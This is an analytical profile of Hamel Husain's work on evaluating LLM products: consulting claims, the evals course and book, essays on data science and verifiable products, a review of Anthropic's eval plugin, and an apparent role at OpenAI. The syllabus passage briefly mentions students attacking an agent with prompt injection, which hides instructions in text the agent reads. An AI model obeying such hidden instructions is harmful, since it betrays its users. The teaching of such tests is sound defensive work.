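Husain said in October 2024 that he had helped more than 30 companies with evals, but he has described only a few of them in detail. He chose which cases to describe, and Parlance Labs chose the testimonials. He acknowledged that building a judge sometimes fails, for instance when a chatbot promises to do anything a user wants, but he didn't name a client where this happened. None of the projects had a control group. The accounts are good evidence that product teams can use these methods and find them helpful, but they can't show how much the methods improved the products.

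The same caution applies to Husain's best-known figure for how much work this takes. hamel.dev's *How much of my development budget should I allocate to evals?* (2025) says that he and his colleagues spent "60-80%" of their development time on "error analysis and evaluation" in the projects they worked on. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted the line in early July 2025, and it was still on Husain's site in November 2026.

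The figure includes the time spent reading traces and understanding failures, which Husain expected to take more effort than building automated tests. He described evaluation as part of normal development, like debugging, rather than a separate budget item. He didn't say how many projects the estimate covered or whether anyone had recorded the hours. Companies came to him because they were having trouble evaluating their products, so their projects probably needed more of this work than most.

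## Teaching, writing and the job at OpenAI

Husain was teaching as well as consulting. In July 2024 he published the post *An Open Course on LLMs, Led by Practitioners*, according to the list on his home page, *Hamel Husain’s Blog*. An undated profile page he wrote links to a free LLM course on Parlance Labs' website, which is probably the same course.

He had also just written a long guide, *What We've Learned From A Year of Building with LLMs*, with fellow practitioners Eugene Yan, Bryan Bischof, Charles Frye, Jason Liu and Shreya Shankar. O'Reilly published it in three parts, the last in June 2024.

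The six also gave a talk based on the guide. According to AI Engineer's speaker profile, they argued that a model rarely gives a company a lasting advantage and discussed switching providers as capabilities and prices change. Husain talked about hiring and objected to job adverts that expect one engineer to be good at everything. He thought a company should first hire people who can build the application, then add data and platform skills as usage grows. It could wait to hire machine learning specialists until the product had produced useful data.

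In 2025 he returned to the subject of bad management in a satirical talk, *How To Build an AI Strategy That Fails*, with Greg Ceccarelli of the software company SpecStory. Their advice included isolating executives from the people doing the work and overspending on GPUs, the chips that run AI models.

### The evals course

Shankar became Husain's main teaching partner. Her biography for their book describes her as a final-year PhD student at UC Berkeley who builds open-source systems for processing data with AI. One of these, DocETL, analyses large collections of text, and people have used it in journalism, law and medicine. She has also studied how people decide what counts as a good answer from an LLM.

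Their course, AI Evals for Engineers and PMs, probably began in spring 2025, since Willison wrote in early July that they had been running it "over the past few months". Students pay to join a cohort, a group that takes the course on the same timetable.

The next cohort of Husain and Shankar's course, *AI Evals For Engineers & PMs*, runs from 30 January to 27 March 2027 and costs $4,500, according to the course page. It includes 15 live sessions, which the instructors also record, and more than 10 hours of office hours. The instructors expect students to spend three to five hours a week on the sessions and another hour or two on optional homework. Students also get a course reader of over 200 pages and free access to every later cohort. Husain's website offered readers 25% off in September 2026, so many students probably pay less than the full price.

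The syllabus now covers more than evals. Students build an agent, an AI system that can use tools and take several steps on its own. They record its traces, find where it fails and write evals for those failures. They also attack it with prompt injection, which hides instructions in text the agent will read, and run experiments to make the agent cheaper and faster.

Husain and Shankar's own count of their students has grown quickly. An undated advert for their free email series, *Ship AI Products with Confidence*, gave it as over 2,000 engineers and product managers. Parlance Labs' website gave 4,500 at some point in 2026, according to AI Engineer's page on the company. By September 2026 the count was over 5,000. These figures are for people taught, and the instructors don't say how many finished. The course page also lists over 1,000 students in the private chat community, so either that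 figure is old or most students never joined.

The page displays six named endorsements, mostly from people with other ties to the instructors. Yan, Bischof and Frye co-wrote the 2024 guide. Harrison Chase runs LangChain, which is on Parlance Labs' client list, and George Siemens of Matter & Space says Husain helped with his company's products. Willison, the sixth, praises Husain's writing. The endorsements are good evidence that other practitioners respect the instructors, but they don't show what students learned. The page links to a separate collection of student reviews.

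### The book

Husain and Shankar also turned their method into a book for O'Reilly, *Evals for AI Engineers* (Shankar and Husain, 2026). By 27 October 2026, the publisher's page had a "Read now" button for members and listed 240 pages and a reading time of more than six hours. An earlier version of the page had listed 225 pages and about two and a half hours, so O'Reilly probably put an unfinished version online first and completed it later.

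Shankar and Husain's book was available online by late October, but there is no firm confirmation that printed copies had gone on sale. The bookseller Adlibris gave 31 October as the publication date, but it still listed 225 pages, so it probably entered the details before the book was finished.

### Data science by another name

Husain's main argument in 2026 was that building AI products still takes data science, even though many teams have stopped doing it. He made it in *The Revenge of the Data Scientist*, a March 2026 essay based on a talk at PyAI Conf. Companies once needed data scientists and machine learning engineers to release anything with AI in it, but now a software team can pay to use another company's model and do without them. Husain argued that training models had never been most of the job. More of it was designing experiments, choosing measurements and working out why an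 unpredictable system had failed, and teams still have to do those things when they use someone else's model.

He described five common mistakes. Teams adopt generic scores, such as "helpfulness", which don't show what is broken. They trust LLM judges without checking them against people's grades. They design experiments badly, for example by asking an LLM for 50 test queries without first looking at what real users ask. They hand the grading to developers or contractors who don't know the subject. And they try to automate the whole process.

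Husain recommended reporting a judge's precision and recall instead of its accuracy. Recall is the share of failures that the judge flags, and precision is the share of the traces it flags that are real failures. The better judge in the earlier example flagged 8 of 10 failures but also 9 good traces, so its recall is 80% and its precision is 47% (8 of 17).

His objection to full automation draws on *Who Validates the Validators?*, a paper by Shankar and her colleagues. It describes "criteria drift", in which people need criteria to grade an LLM's output but work out those criteria partly by grading. A reviewer might start by failing every reply that leaves out a price, then notice that several customers clearly didn't want one. The reviewer changes the rule, and the earlier grades no longer follow it. Husain concluded that an LLM can't look at the data for a team, because the team doesn't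 yet know what it wants.

This seems right for the first round of reading but less convincing as a permanent limit. Once people have settled on their criteria, a model could apply them to thousands of traces and point out the ones that don't fit. Husain's own tools already did part of this. That same month, he and Shankar released a set of "skills", reusable instructions that coding agents can follow to review traces or check a judge. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026), a note on a session Shankar taught, describes one that updates the list of failure types as a person makes notes, checks earlier traces for each new type, and helps choose what the person should read next.

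In the 2026 essay, Husain was mostly asking for different habits, so it conflicts less than it seems to with his 2024 hiring advice, which put machine learning specialists last. An engineer can learn to read traces and check a judge, both skills the course teaches, without changing profession.

A harder objection is that the companies that train the models now create most of the value, so everyone else is doing less important work. Husain acknowledged a version of this, writing that some data scientists believe the action is all at the big labs. His reply shows that plenty of work remains outside them, but not that it pays as well or matters as much. His two main examples add little support. In an OpenAI project, the company's coding agent, Codex, worked for months with access to tests, logs and measurements. In the other example, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had models repeatedly try to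 improve a score measured on data kept out of training. Both show measurement guiding an AI system, but neither involves an ordinary company building on a model it bought.

### Products that are hard to check

In June 2026 Husain published *"It's Hard to Eval" Is a Product Smell* on *Hamel's Blog*. It responded to the objection he heard most often from product teams, that their product was too hard to evaluate. He argued that when a product's makers find its output hard to check, users often do too, so teams should make the product easier to verify before they build evals for it.

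He gave the example of an assistant that answers questions about a company's data. Someone asks for last quarter's net revenue from a product and gets only "$4.21M". The only way to check the figure is to redo the work. In Husain's redesign, the assistant also shows how it defined net revenue, how the total breaks down by region and whether the total matches a report that colleagues already trust. It flags anything it couldn't verify.

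Another example was a tool that drafts long medical reports for workers' compensation claims. In the redesign, a doctor sees the contradictions, key facts and open questions that the AI found in the records, each with a page reference. The doctor has to deal with these before the tool writes the report.

Husain had advised on all three products in the post, but the improved versions are sketches, and he didn't report whether users caught more errors with them. Still, the advice is useful for evals, because a reviewer can grade a cited claim much faster than a long report with no sources.

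### Anthropic's eval tool

Two pieces from later in 2026 examined how much of this work can be automated. In July, Parlance Labs published *Do Automated Evals Work?*, which compared automated eval systems with human labels on 100 traces, according to hamel.dev. A sample that size is enough to expose large gaps but small for measuring rare failures. If a problem affects 5% of traces, 100 traces contain about five examples, and missing one lowers a tool's recall by about 20 percentage points.

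In September, Husain tried a new eval plugin for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He and the engineer Isaac Flath streamed the session live, using conversations from an apartment leasing assistant. Husain described the session in *Claude's new auto eval tool* (2026).

The plugin suggested several possible failures and prompted them to choose one to turn into an eval. They hadn't read any of the conversations yet, so they couldn't tell which failures were real or common. They chose the one it recommended, about how the assistant transferred callers to a person, because they thought a typical user would do the same.

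It then asked them to read long conversations in a text file and report any wrong labels in a separate chat. They eventually asked it to build a web page for this, and used that instead. Later it showed them only the totals for each label and asked whether they would have scored any case differently, which they couldn't answer without seeing the conversations.

A conversation passed the finished eval only if it passed four checks. The assistant had to ask for confirmation exactly once, say nothing between the caller's agreement and the transfer, stay silent after the transfer, and never mention its tools aloud. Husain thought that only the first check needed an LLM judge and that ordinary code could handle the others.

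A combined score like this is hard to act on. If the assistant passed each check 95% of the time, and the failures were unrelated, it would pass all four about 81% of the time. A team that saw 81% couldn't tell whether the assistant failed one check often or each of them occasionally.

The score could also hide a serious problem, because a call that needed no transfer passed as long as none took place. An assistant that correctly made no transfer on 80 of 100 calls but mishandled half of the 20 that needed one would score 90%.

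But the plugin was also better at finding problems than Husain expected. It found issues that other automated approaches had missed, including problems with formatting, voice calls and transferring callers to people. He called it the strongest performance he had seen from a tool working mostly in one go. He gave no count of the issues or false alarms, so this is an expert's impression of one session, not a measurement like the July comparison.

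Husain decided to hold off on using the plugin and stick with the skills he and Shankar had written. Because he co-wrote those skills, he had an obvious interest in the comparison. The plugin's author told him it would change in response to his feedback, so his complaints about the interface may not apply for long. He wanted a tool that helped him explore the conversations before choosing an eval. The plugin was already good at finding issues, so it could probably do that if it showed people the relevant conversations first.

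### The job at OpenAI

By 26 November 2026, the course page described Husain as working in "Applied Evals @ OpenAI" and stated that the course was independent of the instructors' current and former employers. His home page didn't mention the job on 22 November, and neither he nor OpenAI appears to have announced it.

No public source gives his start date or duties. The best clue to his work is OpenAI's job advert for a *Software Engineer, Applied Evals* on the same team. The team turns complicated, valuable tasks from customers' work into repeatable tests that guide model training and product quality. Its engineers start by building prototypes with users.

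This is close to what Husain did for clients, except that a test at OpenAI could affect a model that many companies use. At Rechat, he could improve the prompts, the surrounding software and a fine-tuned model, but only for one company. If he does the work in the advert, he will be applying his argument about measurement at the kind of lab that some data scientists told him was the only place that mattered.

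Husain already had some connection with OpenAI. He and Jim Blomo presented customer case studies and OpenAI's eval tools in an undated online session, *How OpenAI Customers Use Evals To Build Better AI Products*. Staff from OpenAI and Anthropic had also taken the evals course.

It isn't clear whether Husain had joined OpenAI, or agreed to, when he reviewed Anthropic's plugin on 30 September. He doesn't mention the job in the review. If he had already joined or agreed to, he should have told readers, since the two companies compete. The job wouldn't change much about his criticisms, though, because he showed screenshots of the steps he objected to and had been telling teams for years to read their data first.

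The future of Parlance Labs is also unclear. It was advertising eval projects in April 2026, and in late November AI Engineer still described it as a consultancy that Husain runs. But the firm itself hasn't said publicly whether it takes new clients now that he has a job elsewhere.

An undated AI Council biography also lists him as a member of the research and development team at Answer.AI, Howard's lab, and as a scout for the investment firm Bain Capital. It describes him as an independent consultant, so it was probably written before he joined OpenAI. The current course page mentions neither the Answer.AI role nor the Bain Capital one.
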